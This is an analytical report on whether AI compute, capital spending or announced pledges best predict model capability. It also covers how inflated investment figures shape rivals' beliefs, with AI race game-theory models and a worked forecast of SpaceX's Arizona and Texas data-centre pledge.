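Growth in chip sales slowed from sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold, yet capability growth more than doubled, which doesn't fit well with the idea that compute growth sets the pace. The most likely explanation is that reasoning, a new method, gave developers a better use for compute they already had. The lag between buying chips and releasing models may also explain part of it, since the chips sold in 2023 would mostly have contributed to models from 2024 onwards.

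OpenAI's record fits the theory better, because its compute grew more steadily than the industry's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, so its compute grew 3.7-fold and then 4.5-fold. Its best ECI score rose from 126 to 155 over the same two years, by about 16 points in the first and 12 in the second. Roughly equal multiples of compute therefore came with roughly equal gains, but two years are a very small sample, and the gains also reflect all of OpenAI's algorithmic improvements in that time.

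If the 14-point trend holds, a nine-month delay corresponds to about 10 points and a four-month delay to about 5. The most recent leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 174 in November, above the roughly 168 expected from the earlier trend (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index that month, which may explain part of the difference.

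### Companies: who had the compute and who led

Capital spending is a bad guide to which company has the best model. Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025, more than Alphabet or Meta, but the only Amazon model in Epoch AI's index scored 124 in December 2024, 19 points below OpenAI's best model that month. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have led the index since early 2026, own very little hardware. They rent it from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, so the capital spending behind their models appears mostly in those companies' accounts.

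The compute that each developer actually uses predicts capability much better. The table below shows how far each developer should trail OpenAI, calculated by applying the delay formula to its median estimated compute in December 2025, assuming fourfold growth. The delay is converted into ECI points at 14 a year. The last two columns give the actual gap between OpenAI's best model and the other developer's.

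| Developer | Compute, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Predicted gap | Gap at end of 2025 | Gap in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | | | |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 4 points | 5 points | 1 point ahead |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 6 points | 22 points | 7 points |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 11 points | 8 points | 6 points |

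For three of the four developers, the prediction for the end of 2025 was within 3 points, about the margin of error on a single model's score. The close fit is probably due a little to luck. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million, so Google DeepMind could easily have had more compute than OpenAI, and the formula doesn't account for how much of each total goes to serving users.

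Meta was the exception. It had more chips than SpaceXAI, but its best model was still Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, which scored 133. Meta had only begun using many of its chips for frontier AI in late 2025. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 153, and by August its gap was close to the one expected from its compute. Chips alone didn't give Meta a good model, but they may have allowed it to catch up quickly once it had reorganised its research.

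Anthropic overtook OpenAI despite spending less on compute. Its cloud bill was just over 40 per cent of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, and its Claude Fable 5 took first place on the index in June 2026. If its fourth-quarter spending matches its third, Anthropic will spend about $29 billion on compute this year, compared with the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed. However, both companies' totals include the cost of serving users, and Anthropic may spend more on research than its total suggests.

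Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate and that its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend. The company credited more compute and organisational investment. This is useful evidence because the company knows how much compute it uses, which outsiders can only estimate. But the company didn't separate the two causes, and companies have reasons to play down the role of AI in building AI. In an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

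### Countries: compute, pledges and the best model

The United States has by far the most compute and the best models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. The formula, applied to those shares, puts China more than two years behind at 2.5-fold annual growth and 17 months behind even at fourfold annual growth.

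China's developers are much closer than that. One measure of their lag is how much earlier an American model reached the ECI score of the best Chinese model at the time. By this measure, DeepSeek's R1 was about five weeks behind in January 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 was seven and a half months behind in December 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind in July 2026. Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led Alibaba's by 54 rating points in a contest where people vote for the better of two answers. With a lead that size, people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58 per cent of the time.

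National totals overstate the difference in the compute available to AI developers. Much of the American compute serves users around the world or selects advertisements, and Chinese companies may rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. Stewart (2026), in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. Still, no plausible correction would shrink the sevenfold difference enough to match the four-month gap in capability.

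China gets less compute for its money, too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's own chips, has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s and has an estimated cost of $6.4 billion. That is about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $31,000 at Stargate's Abilene campus. Epoch AI appears to use the same cost per unit of power for both, so the gap mostly reflects how much more electricity Huawei's chips need for the same work. Cheaper construction in China would narrow it. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

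More money wouldn't necessarily fix this, because China can't buy enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has access to 73 times as much of the usable high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need as Huawei does, and that it will still have access to 11 times as much in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that if the United States exported 3 million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, they would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A US export licence could therefore change China's computing power by more than any Chinese fund announced so far.

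Large public pledges have not brought countries close to the frontier. Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in 2025. In April 2026, France's best-known developer, Mistral, released a model that scored 143 on the ECI, a level OpenAI had reached 16 months earlier. Little of the pledged money could have produced running chips by then, so the result is a fair test of forecasts that treated the pledge as spending, but not yet of the investment itself. Epoch AI's series contains no Indian model.

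### Following at lower cost, and the dispute over distillation

Compute may matter less to developers that follow the leader. They know which methods work, so they can skip many of the experiments that take up most of a leader's research budget. They also learn from publications, rumours and the behaviour of released models.

MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, about one thirty-fifth of what OpenAI spent in 2024. At fourfold annual growth, that should put it more than two and a half years behind OpenAI. But its M2.5 model, released in February 2026, scored about the same as OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier.

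Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, could explain some of this. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models, more than it attributes to DeepSeek or Moonshot. MiniMax also used the largest share of its research compute for final training runs, as would be expected if it relied on other companies' experiments. But Denain and Wu point out that Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 per cent without its video models, and they consider three companies too few to settle the question.

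Reuters reported in November 2026 that one US official called distillation of American models the main reason for China's progress in closing the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If it is the main reason, Chinese models depend on American ones, and the gap would widen if American companies managed to block distillation. The gap should stay at several months even if they block it, however, if distillation is only a minor cause.

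Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of followers' models, since followers can tailor them to tests that already exist. But on Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability, the leading freely downloadable model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in October 2026, only slightly longer than the lag on general benchmarks.

The falling cost of AI helps followers most. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. On one PhD-level science test, the cost of scoring 75 per cent fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Other estimates vary widely by test and method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year and cites earlier results ranging from threefold to a thousandfold.

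These figures measure the cost of running models, not of training them. If the training cost of a given score fell equally fast, a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute would be about nine months behind, and a follower with a thirty-fifth would be about 17 months behind. Both estimates are closer to the actual Chinese lags than the earlier predictions, but they are still too long.

Cheaper AI doesn't reduce what a leader has to spend. The 13-fold fall applies to a score that someone has already reached, and the first developer to reach a new score pays the full price. Total spending also keeps rising because, as Axios notes, usage grows faster than costs fall. A government can get last year's best capability with a small budget spent late, but leading requires a large share of the world's compute at the time. The same pledge could therefore be ample for the first goal and far too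 small for the second.

### Pledges, capex or compute in operation

Of these measures, the compute a developer has in operation best predicts how capable its models are. At the end of 2025, ranking the five leading developers by compute put four of them in nearly the right order, and the fifth, Meta, fit the ranking within eight months. Compute didn't predict that Anthropic would take the lead in 2026, and it greatly overstates how far followers fall behind in capability.

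Capital spending is a useful guide to the industry's total capability but not to how companies rank, because the company that buys a chip is often not the one that uses it. Pledges are the worst guide, because it is uncertain both whether the money will be spent and what it will buy. Compute in operation is also an imperfect guide, because H100-equivalents measure raw calculations. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

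The best measure's main drawback is that it arrives late. Epoch AI published its estimates for December 2025 in September 2026, by which time Anthropic had already passed OpenAI. For forecasting models due within six to nine months, the most useful evidence is what developers and their landlords have disclosed about running capacity. For one to two years ahead, chip orders, capex forecasts and contracts showing who will use the chips are better. Beyond that, the best evidence is which campuses are under construction, and a pledge with no site, chip order or customer adds very little.

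## How announced sums change what rivals believe and do

A pledge with no site, chip order or customer can still change a rival's budget, because the rival sees the headline years before anyone can check the accounts. In the best-documented AI case, the sum was an American estimate of Chinese spending rather than a pledge, and its origin is still unclear.

### The $70 billion figure

On 26 July 2018, Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, who oversaw intelligence for the US Air Force, told a breakfast meeting in Washington that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Jamieson called China's vision a "true moonshot" and said China wanted an AI industry with $150 billion in cash by 2030. That figure closely matches the target in China's 2017 AI plan of an industry worth 1 trillion yuan, so Jamieson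 was probably describing a sales target as cash.

Jamieson invited the audience to compare this with American spending, and reporters and commentators did. Pawlyk's *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared the figure with the $7.4 billion that the Pentagon spent on emerging technologies in fiscal 2017, about a third of it on AI. The Next Web (2018) compared it with US spending of "a couple billion", and Forbes' *Artificial Intelligence, China And The US* (2018) cited it as evidence that China's commitment was very well funded. A year after the speech, two commentators in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, compared it with the about $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research in fiscal 2020.

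These comparisons use figures that measure different things. As Acharya and Arnold pointed out, Jamieson had given a total for AI systems without saying that the money was for research, or even that it was public. Other writers made the same mistake with announced funds. The Conversation's list of Chinese government spending included a venture capital fund that was "expected to invest" more than $30 billion. Some commentators compared Tianjin's $15 billion AI fund, a multi-year fundraising target, with the US government's past research budgets.

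About 17 months after the speech, Acharya and Arnold, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated that the Chinese government spent $2.0–8.4 billion on AI research and development in 2018. They had very low certainty about that range and low to moderate confidence that the total was a few billion dollars, but they were surer that it was not in the tens of billions. China's total reported public research spending that year was about $63 billion, so $70 billion a year for AI research alone would have exceeded it.

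Two months later Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, applied the US government's definition of AI research to Chinese grants. They found only $138 million in 2018 that was even partly comparable with American spending, for which the US budget estimate was about $973 million in fiscal 2020. The $138 million is a lower bound, because the two largest programmes they examined accounted for only about a tenth of China's non-defence research spending, and they concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the rest.

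The two studies show that it was a mistake to use the $70 billion figure as a measure of public research. They don't show that Jamieson was wrong, because Chinese companies may have spent far more than the government did, and nobody can check the figure without a published method.

### Did the correction spread?

Specialist readers probably saw Acharya and Arnold's study. MIT Technology Review reported that the $70 billion figure had helped to spread fear in Washington that the United States was losing an AI arms race, and that the new estimates contradicted this. South China Morning Post covered the study in *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*, and the newsletter Gradient Flow shared it. A columnist at The Next Web wrote that lower military spending "doesn't matter" and concluded from the study that China was probably outspending the United States on AI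 research overall. Acharya and Arnold had concluded only that the two governments' spending was of the same order of magnitude.

Later estimates were more careful. Researchers at CSET counted Chinese military contracts from 2020 and estimated that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The South China Morning Post gave a range of $1.6–2.7 billion, compared with $0.8–1.3 billion for the Pentagon, a figure that excludes drones and other unmanned systems. But commentators still cite fund sizes. In 2026, the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* mentioned an $8.2 billion Chinese fund "solely for machine-learning startups". This appears to be the 60 billion yuan national AI fund, which got its money from another state fund.

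American policy had already changed before the correction. In September 2018, a House subcommittee recommended more government spending on AI research to keep up with China, according to The Next Web (2018). In February 2019, President Trump signed an order to prioritise AI in federal research spending. The Pentagon's planned spending on AI research rose from about $1.4 billion in fiscal 2019 to $4 billion in fiscal 2020.

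Jamieson's $70 billion estimate probably doesn't explain this increase, because it most likely gave officials a number for something they already believed. Axios (2017) had already reported in December that China seemed to intend to spend "much, much more" than the United States on AI research, though it admitted that comprehensive numbers didn't exist. Brookings describes how China's national plan of July 2017 and its official rhetoric had also unsettled Washington.

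### Why announcers inflate

Announcing a large sum brings prestige and can help Chinese local officials win promotion, since they often move on before a fund has to raise its money. Some targets were implausible from the start. Acharya and Arnold cite a Hubei fund that hoped to raise 1 trillion yuan, about a third of the province's annual output. A Xinjiang fund aimed for "trillions" in a region that produced less than 1 trillion yuan a year.

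Companies inflate their pledges partly to bargain with governments. Between January and September 2025, Stargate, Apple, Nvidia and Meta each pledged about $500 billion or $600 billion in the United States. These companies have very different businesses and budgets, so their spending plans are unlikely to have produced such similar totals. They all had reasons to please a president who was setting tariffs and chip export rules, and they could match the previous company's figure at almost no expense.

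A large announced sum can also attract suppliers and investors. A power company is more willing to build a substation for a customer that says it will spend billions, and a lender may worry less if other lenders seem to be joining. A young company that has to raise its money first therefore has more reason to exaggerate than one that pays from its own cash flow.

The rival's officials may then repeat the inflated figure because it helps them. An agency that wants a bigger budget, for example, has little reason to question it. MIT Technology Review noted that the Pentagon was using fear of China to recruit help from technology companies.

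### Which pledges a rival should believe

International relations scholars call a statement or action a costly signal if the sender would lose money, votes or reputation by failing to follow through. A promise that can be broken without such losses carries little information, because both sincere and bluffing governments would make it.

Suppose a bluffer gains *g* from being believed, has a probability *p* of being caught and loses *k* if that happens. Bluffing pays whenever

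*g > p × k*

The press covered only three of the 88 companies that missed their corporate emissions targets. If it exposes missed investment pledges just as rarely, the loss from being caught would have to be about 29 times the gain to deter a bluff, and few announcements carry a penalty that large.

CSET's 2023 brief on AI signals, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, describes four kinds of cost. A sender can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink costs at the start, accept instalment costs that fall due later, or pay reducible costs, which it can offset over time. Their examples are mostly about safety and military policy, such as promises to test models and investments in testing facilities. Investment pledges can be sorted in the same way:

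| Cost | When the announcer pays | Example | How far to believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Nvidia's $100 billion letter of intent with OpenAI | Hardly at all |
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its word | A capex forecast to shareholders | Mostly, give or take a quarter |
| Instalment | Later, at intervals | Anthropic's cloud contracts, much of which it owes whether or not it uses the capacity | Largely, if it can raise the money |
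| Reducible | At the start, but it can recover some | Land and buildings that another company would take over | As evidence of a data centre, but not of who will use it |
| Sunk | Already paid | The 618 megawatts of computers delivered at Abilene | Almost fully |

A capex forecast is more credible than a White House pledge from the same company because shareholders read it and react, as they did in October 2022, when Meta's share price fell. Meta's $600 billion promise is so loosely defined that it barely constrains the company.

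*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two problems that make costly signals less reliable for AI. First, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that expects enormous gains from powerful AI. Second, intentions change when the people in charge do. The paper is about promises not to use AI against other countries, but both problems also apply to spending. For example, a change of government ended the UK's exascale supercomputer.

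Even a fully believable signal may show only that a company has computing power. A rival who sees 618 megawatts at Abilene still has to guess how much of it OpenAI will use for research and how much to serve customers.

### What happens in models when rivals misjudge each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of an AI race. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

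A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes just enough risk to stay ahead. Its safety is the gap between the top two teams divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

*s = Δ / e*

A leader far in front can be careful, while one with a rival close behind takes less care. Armstrong and colleagues also found that disaster was least likely when no team knew any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, their formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster in that case. The chance rises to 67 per cent if each team knows only its own capability or if both teams know both capabilities.

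The model doesn't include bluffing, but its formula can show what a bluff would do. Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the true gap in capability is 0.6. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25 per cent. If the weaker team then announces a huge investment that misleads the leader into thinking the gap is only 0.2, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.25 and the risk rises to 75 per cent, although the weaker team is no more capable than before.

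Suppose instead that the leader bluffs, and the weaker team believes the gap is 0.6 when it is 0.2. A team that thinks it is far behind gains less from taking risks, so the weaker team raises its safety from 0.05 to 0.15. If the leader knows this, it can raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.35 and still win.

| Who inflates | True gap | Gap the rival believes | Risk without the bluff | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
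| The weaker team | 0.6 | 0.2 | 25% | 75% |
| The leader | 0.2 | 0.6 | 75% | 65% |

In this example, the weaker team's bluff does far more harm than the leader's bluff does good. The size of each effect depends on the numbers chosen, but its direction follows from the formula.

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, and uses a number *m*, called decisiveness, for how much a small lead matters. If one state's performance is 0.1 higher than the other's, it wins 52 per cent of the time when *m* is 1 and 65 per cent when *m* is 6. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins.

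Decisiveness also determines whether knowing the truth about each other makes rivals safer. When information is public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are nearly level race harder. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is safer than private information until decisiveness (*m*) reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

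It isn't clear how decisive a lead in resources is in AI. Scaling laws make the return on extra compute fairly predictable, which suggests that a lead is highly decisive. Yet Anthropic took the lead in 2026 with less compute than OpenAI, so a moderate lead in resources doesn't determine who wins.

Neither model can predict how much money a rival will spend in response to a pledge, because each side's capability is fixed and the only choice is how much safety to give up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) comes closer, because its rival chooses whether to bring its next investment forward. A laboratory publishes verified evidence that its AI has a dangerous ability, which also suggests that the laboratory is ahead. The rival speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory is likely enough to be ahead. For example, if moving early is worth 10 when the laboratory is ahead and 2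 when it is not, and costs 6 including the added risk, the rival must be at least 50 per cent sure that the laboratory is ahead.

In Ding's model, the most advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they lose the most if a rival speeds up. A sensible rival takes this into account when it reads a warning. Rivals should probably discount investment pledges too, though for a different reason. The organisations that most need investors or political favour have the most to gain from announcing pledges.

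Two other models from 2026 examine whether companies would slow down together. In *Racing to Ruin*, when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm would stop if and only if its rivals stopped. If firms can't observe each other well, each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both racing and slowing down are stable outcomes at intermediate levels of risk, so the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In that situation, a large pledge could do damage even if nobody paid it, by convincing a rival that slowing down together was no longer possible.

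Limited experimental evidence suggests that people respond to rivals more than to risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half, but each unsafe move also raised the player's chance of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe move, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

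The researchers also ran tests they hadn't planned in advance, so these results are only suggestive. In their fullest models, the odds of an unsafe move were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an opponent's unsafe move. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but that result was significant in only one of the two fullest models. Players saw their opponents' real moves, whereas a pledge shows only what a rival says it will do.

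### Missiles, satellites and company forecasts

The closest historical parallel to an inflated pledge is the "missile gap". In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that Soviet leaders hoped to convince the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. Instead, the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had produced more than 1,000.

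Khrushchev's claims were the weaker team's bluff from the table above, and they left him facing a much larger American arsenal than he might have faced if he had said nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States might not have pursued such a risky build-up if Soviet leaders had backed up their claims.

Backing up a claim doesn't always calm a rival. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. President Eisenhower, who hadn't made speed a priority, sped up the American programme, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this reaction to the small gap between the two countries in satellites, which meant that proof of Soviet progress made the race look winnable. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and didn't set off a race with its neighbours.

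Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence that it is correct. The same two governments competed in both missiles and satellites, and the launch of Sputnik probably made Khrushchev's boast about missiles more believable, so the two reactions are hard to separate.

Evidence on companies is also mixed. Ding cites Heinle and colleagues (2025), who found that short-term earnings forecasts can attract investment by rivals, because a good forecast suggests that the market has a future. But in other models that Ding reviews, a company announces a breakthrough to persuade a competitor to give up. In Ding's own model, news of a leader's progress makes catching up more valuable if the lead is still open to challenge, but discourages the rival if the lead is insurmountable.

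By that test, announcements by leading AI companies are more likely to provoke their closest American and Chinese rivals than to deter them, because those rivals are only months behind.

Reactions between cloud companies are harder to detect. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all raised their 2026 capex forecasts between January and July, but they may have been reacting to the same news rather than to each other. Higher component prices could explain the entire increase in the four largest companies' total, and all four were seeing strong customer demand.

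According to Ding, OpenAI said it launched an effort to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough. A few months earlier, Anthropic had announced that an unreleased model could find serious flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI soon expanded its programme giving selected users access to its cybersecurity tools. Ding does not call this expansion a reaction, because the programme had been running since February and nobody can tell from public records whether Anthropic's news changed OpenAI's plans.

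### Did Stargate prompt pledges abroad?

Several governments announced large AI investments soon after the White House event on 21 January 2025. Officials' statements and plans from before that date are better evidence of whether these governments were reacting to the event than the timing is.

| Pledge | Timing | Evidence of a link to Stargate |
|---|---|---|
| China's 60 billion yuan national AI fund | Registered on 17 January 2025 | None: it came four days earlier |
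| France's €109 billion | February 2025 | President Macron made the comparison himself |
| The EU's €200 billion InvestAI | February 2025 | Mostly timing |
| China's 1 trillion yuan venture capital fund | March 2025 | Timing only |
| Stargate UAE | May 2025 | Direct, but as a partner and not a rival |

The clearest case is France, where Macron said on television that the €109 billion was, for France, the equivalent of what the United States had announced with Stargate. The United States has about five times as many people as France, so the two sums were roughly equal per person. His comparison shows that he measured the French total against Stargate, but not that Stargate brought in the money. France had planned the Paris summit where he presented the total well before Stargate was announced in January, and most of the investors were private or foreign companies with their own reasons to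 build data centres. Stargate may have had more effect on how French officials added up the investments than on the investments themselves.

The EU was already planning more AI computing in December 2024, six weeks before Stargate was announced, when it chose the first seven sites for its "AI factories". These are computing centres for start-ups and researchers, smaller than the gigafactories planned under InvestAI. Stargate may still have influenced the size of InvestAI's headline figure. But European leaders also had a reason to act after DeepSeek released its R1 model, one day before the Stargate announcement. R1 suggested that a smaller budget could produce a very good model. The gigafactory part of InvestAI later grew, reportedly because of interest from bidders.

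The Chinese venture capital fund doesn't look much like an answer to Stargate. It covers several technologies and lasts 20 years, while Stargate was supposed to spend its money on data centres within four years. China has responded strongly to foreign AI news before, but that news was a demonstration rather than a pledge. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the British company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players. According to Brookings, a "fever" followed in China's technology community, and the national AI plan came a little over a year later. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If they read private pledges the same way, an announcement made beside the president would look even more like government policy.

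The Gulf states were customers and investors more than rivals. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was one of Stargate's original funders, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) also promised tens of billions to France and $1.4 trillion to the United States. Treating all of these as separate national responses may count the same investors several times. When an 80,000 Hours interviewer described an OpenAI press release that presented a data-centre deal in the UAE as a win for democracy, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member and one of the three writers of the CSET brief on signals, said that this "certainly looks cynical to me". The press release was probably aimed at American officials, who control chip exports.

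The position paper *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) compares countries' computing build-outs to the nuclear arms race, noting that many are expanding even when the near-term purpose is unclear. That reasonably describes some programmes, including India's, where most of the chips on offer had no users. But governments can overbuy hardware because they copy one another or because each overestimates its own demand, and the spending looks the same in both cases.

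### Deterrence, self-fulfilment and discounting

Some states stay out of races they expect to lose, so big announcements could deter rivals, but they are weaker evidence of a lead than working weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues give Argentina and Brazil as examples of countries that could build nuclear weapons but don't, partly because everyone knows how far behind they would be. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that a laggard that isn't very capable will avoid using a risky technology unless it catches up. A $500 billion pledge with one campus under construction shows a much smaller lead than the nuclear powers had, and China has good reasons to think it can keep up.

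The argument that pledges fulfil themselves has more support. If suppliers believe a pledge, they build factories and power lines earlier, which makes the project easier to finish. Oracle has raised tens of billions of dollars for its part of Stargate, a project many people doubted in January 2025. But its lenders could rely on OpenAI's signed contract, worth more than $300 billion, as well as the announcement. Nvidia's letter of intent with OpenAI also included an impressive figure but was not a binding contract, and the companies abandoned it within months.

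A third view is that well-informed rivals ignore inflated sums. Many did discount Stargate. When it was announced, SoftBank had about $32 billion in cash and Oracle about $12 billion, and traders on a prediction market put the chance of full delivery at around 27 per cent. A foreign finance ministry could quickly have compared the pledge with the companies' cash.

But a government that gives Stargate a 27 per cent chance should still respond if its loss from falling behind would be more than about 3.7 times the cost of responding. Officials who expect AI to decide military or economic power will nearly always think the loss would be that large. They may therefore respond to a pledge they don't believe, so a rival's new budget is poor evidence that the original pledge was credible.

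## Forecasting a new pledge: a worked example

A government deciding how to respond to a rival's pledge can make its own forecast from public documents. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, which also builds and rents out AI data centres, made a pledge on 12 November 2026 that is a good test case. Reuters' *SpaceX plans over $74 billion investment in Texas, Arizona AI campuses* (2026) reports that the company expects to spend roughly $50 billion on a campus in Cochise County, Arizona, and more than $24 billion at its Starbase site in Texas. The forecast below uses evidence up to 5 December, four days before public votes on both sites.

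### Turning the announcement into a question

SpaceX itself would do the spending, since it told Cochise County that it will "build, own and operate" the Arizona campus (Tucson Daily Brief, *SpaceX asks Cochise County to keep its Dec. 9 data center hearing*, 2026). Reports of the announcement give no date for spending the full sum, so a forecaster has to choose one. The end of 2029 seems fair, because *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses that face votes* (Sean, 2026) reports that construction in Arizona could start in March 2027.

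It is harder to tell what the money is for. Dividing $50 billion by the Arizona campus's planned 6 GW gives only $8.3 billion per gigawatt. If total power is 1.3 times IT power, the campus has 4.6 GW of IT power. At Epoch AI's prices per gigawatt of IT power ($12 billion for the site and $26 billion for the computers), the site would cost $55 billion and the computers $120 billion. So $50 billion is close to the cost of either the whole campus without computers or one of its four phases with them, about $44 billion.

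The Texas figure seems to include chips. Occhino (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers*, reports that the state has issued an air permit for 750 MW of gas turbines. That is enough for about 0.58 GW of IT power, which would cost $22 billion with computers. (Some turbines may be spares, in which case the IT power is lower.)

We therefore have to specify whether spending includes chips. The question is how much SpaceX and its lenders will have spent on the two campuses, including the computers in them, by the end of 2027 and by the end of 2029. If the $74 billion includes chips, it buys 1.95 GW of IT power, which is the "full plan" used below.

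### Money already counted elsewhere

In October SpaceX raised its fleet-wide target to at least 13 GW by the end of 2027, from 1.7 GW in September. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, estimates that this would cost at least $225 billion in 2027 alone. The new campuses are presumably part of that plan, so the share of new money is zero if the forecast will be added to a total that already includes SpaceX's capex. It is 100 per cent if the forecast covers only these two sites.

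The total should also exclude rent from customers. SpaceX committed some of the Texas money before the announcement, including $220 million for Brownsville's water systems. *Elon Musk's SpaceX data centers face key votes on same day* (Giella, 2026) reports SpaceX's statement that the project has created more than 3,000 construction jobs. The earlier spending still counts because the forecast covers total spending at each site.

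### Choosing a base rate

Other giant campuses, which typically take 2 to 2.5 years to reach their first gigawatt, are a better comparison for the new pledge than the big cloud companies' record of spending 0.77 to 1.22 times their forecasts. Those were one-year forecasts from companies with plans well under way.

SpaceX has built faster than that. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) report in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* that it built 300 MW at its first Memphis site in 122 days and 200 MW at its second in six months, both by converting existing buildings. They expected its first site on bare ground to reach 450–500 MW about five months after the walls started going up.

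The forecast uses SpaceX's pace for Texas, which resembles these projects because SpaceX will generate its own power there. It uses the industry's pace for Arizona, because the campus there starts from bare ground and depends on the grid.

If nothing stops the Texas project, by the end of 2027 SpaceX finishes the buildings for $7 billion and installs half of the computers for $7.5 billion, a total of $14.5 billion. It spends the rest of the $22 billion by 2029.

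The forecast assumes that work in Arizona starts in September 2027, six months after the earliest date. SpaceX then spends $3.5 billion by the end of that year, a quarter of the first phase's $14 billion site cost. At the industry's pace, the campus reaches 1 GW, two-thirds of the first phase, around the end of 2029. By then SpaceX has paid $34 billion, made up of $14 billion for the site and $20 billion for computers.

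### Permits, power and finance

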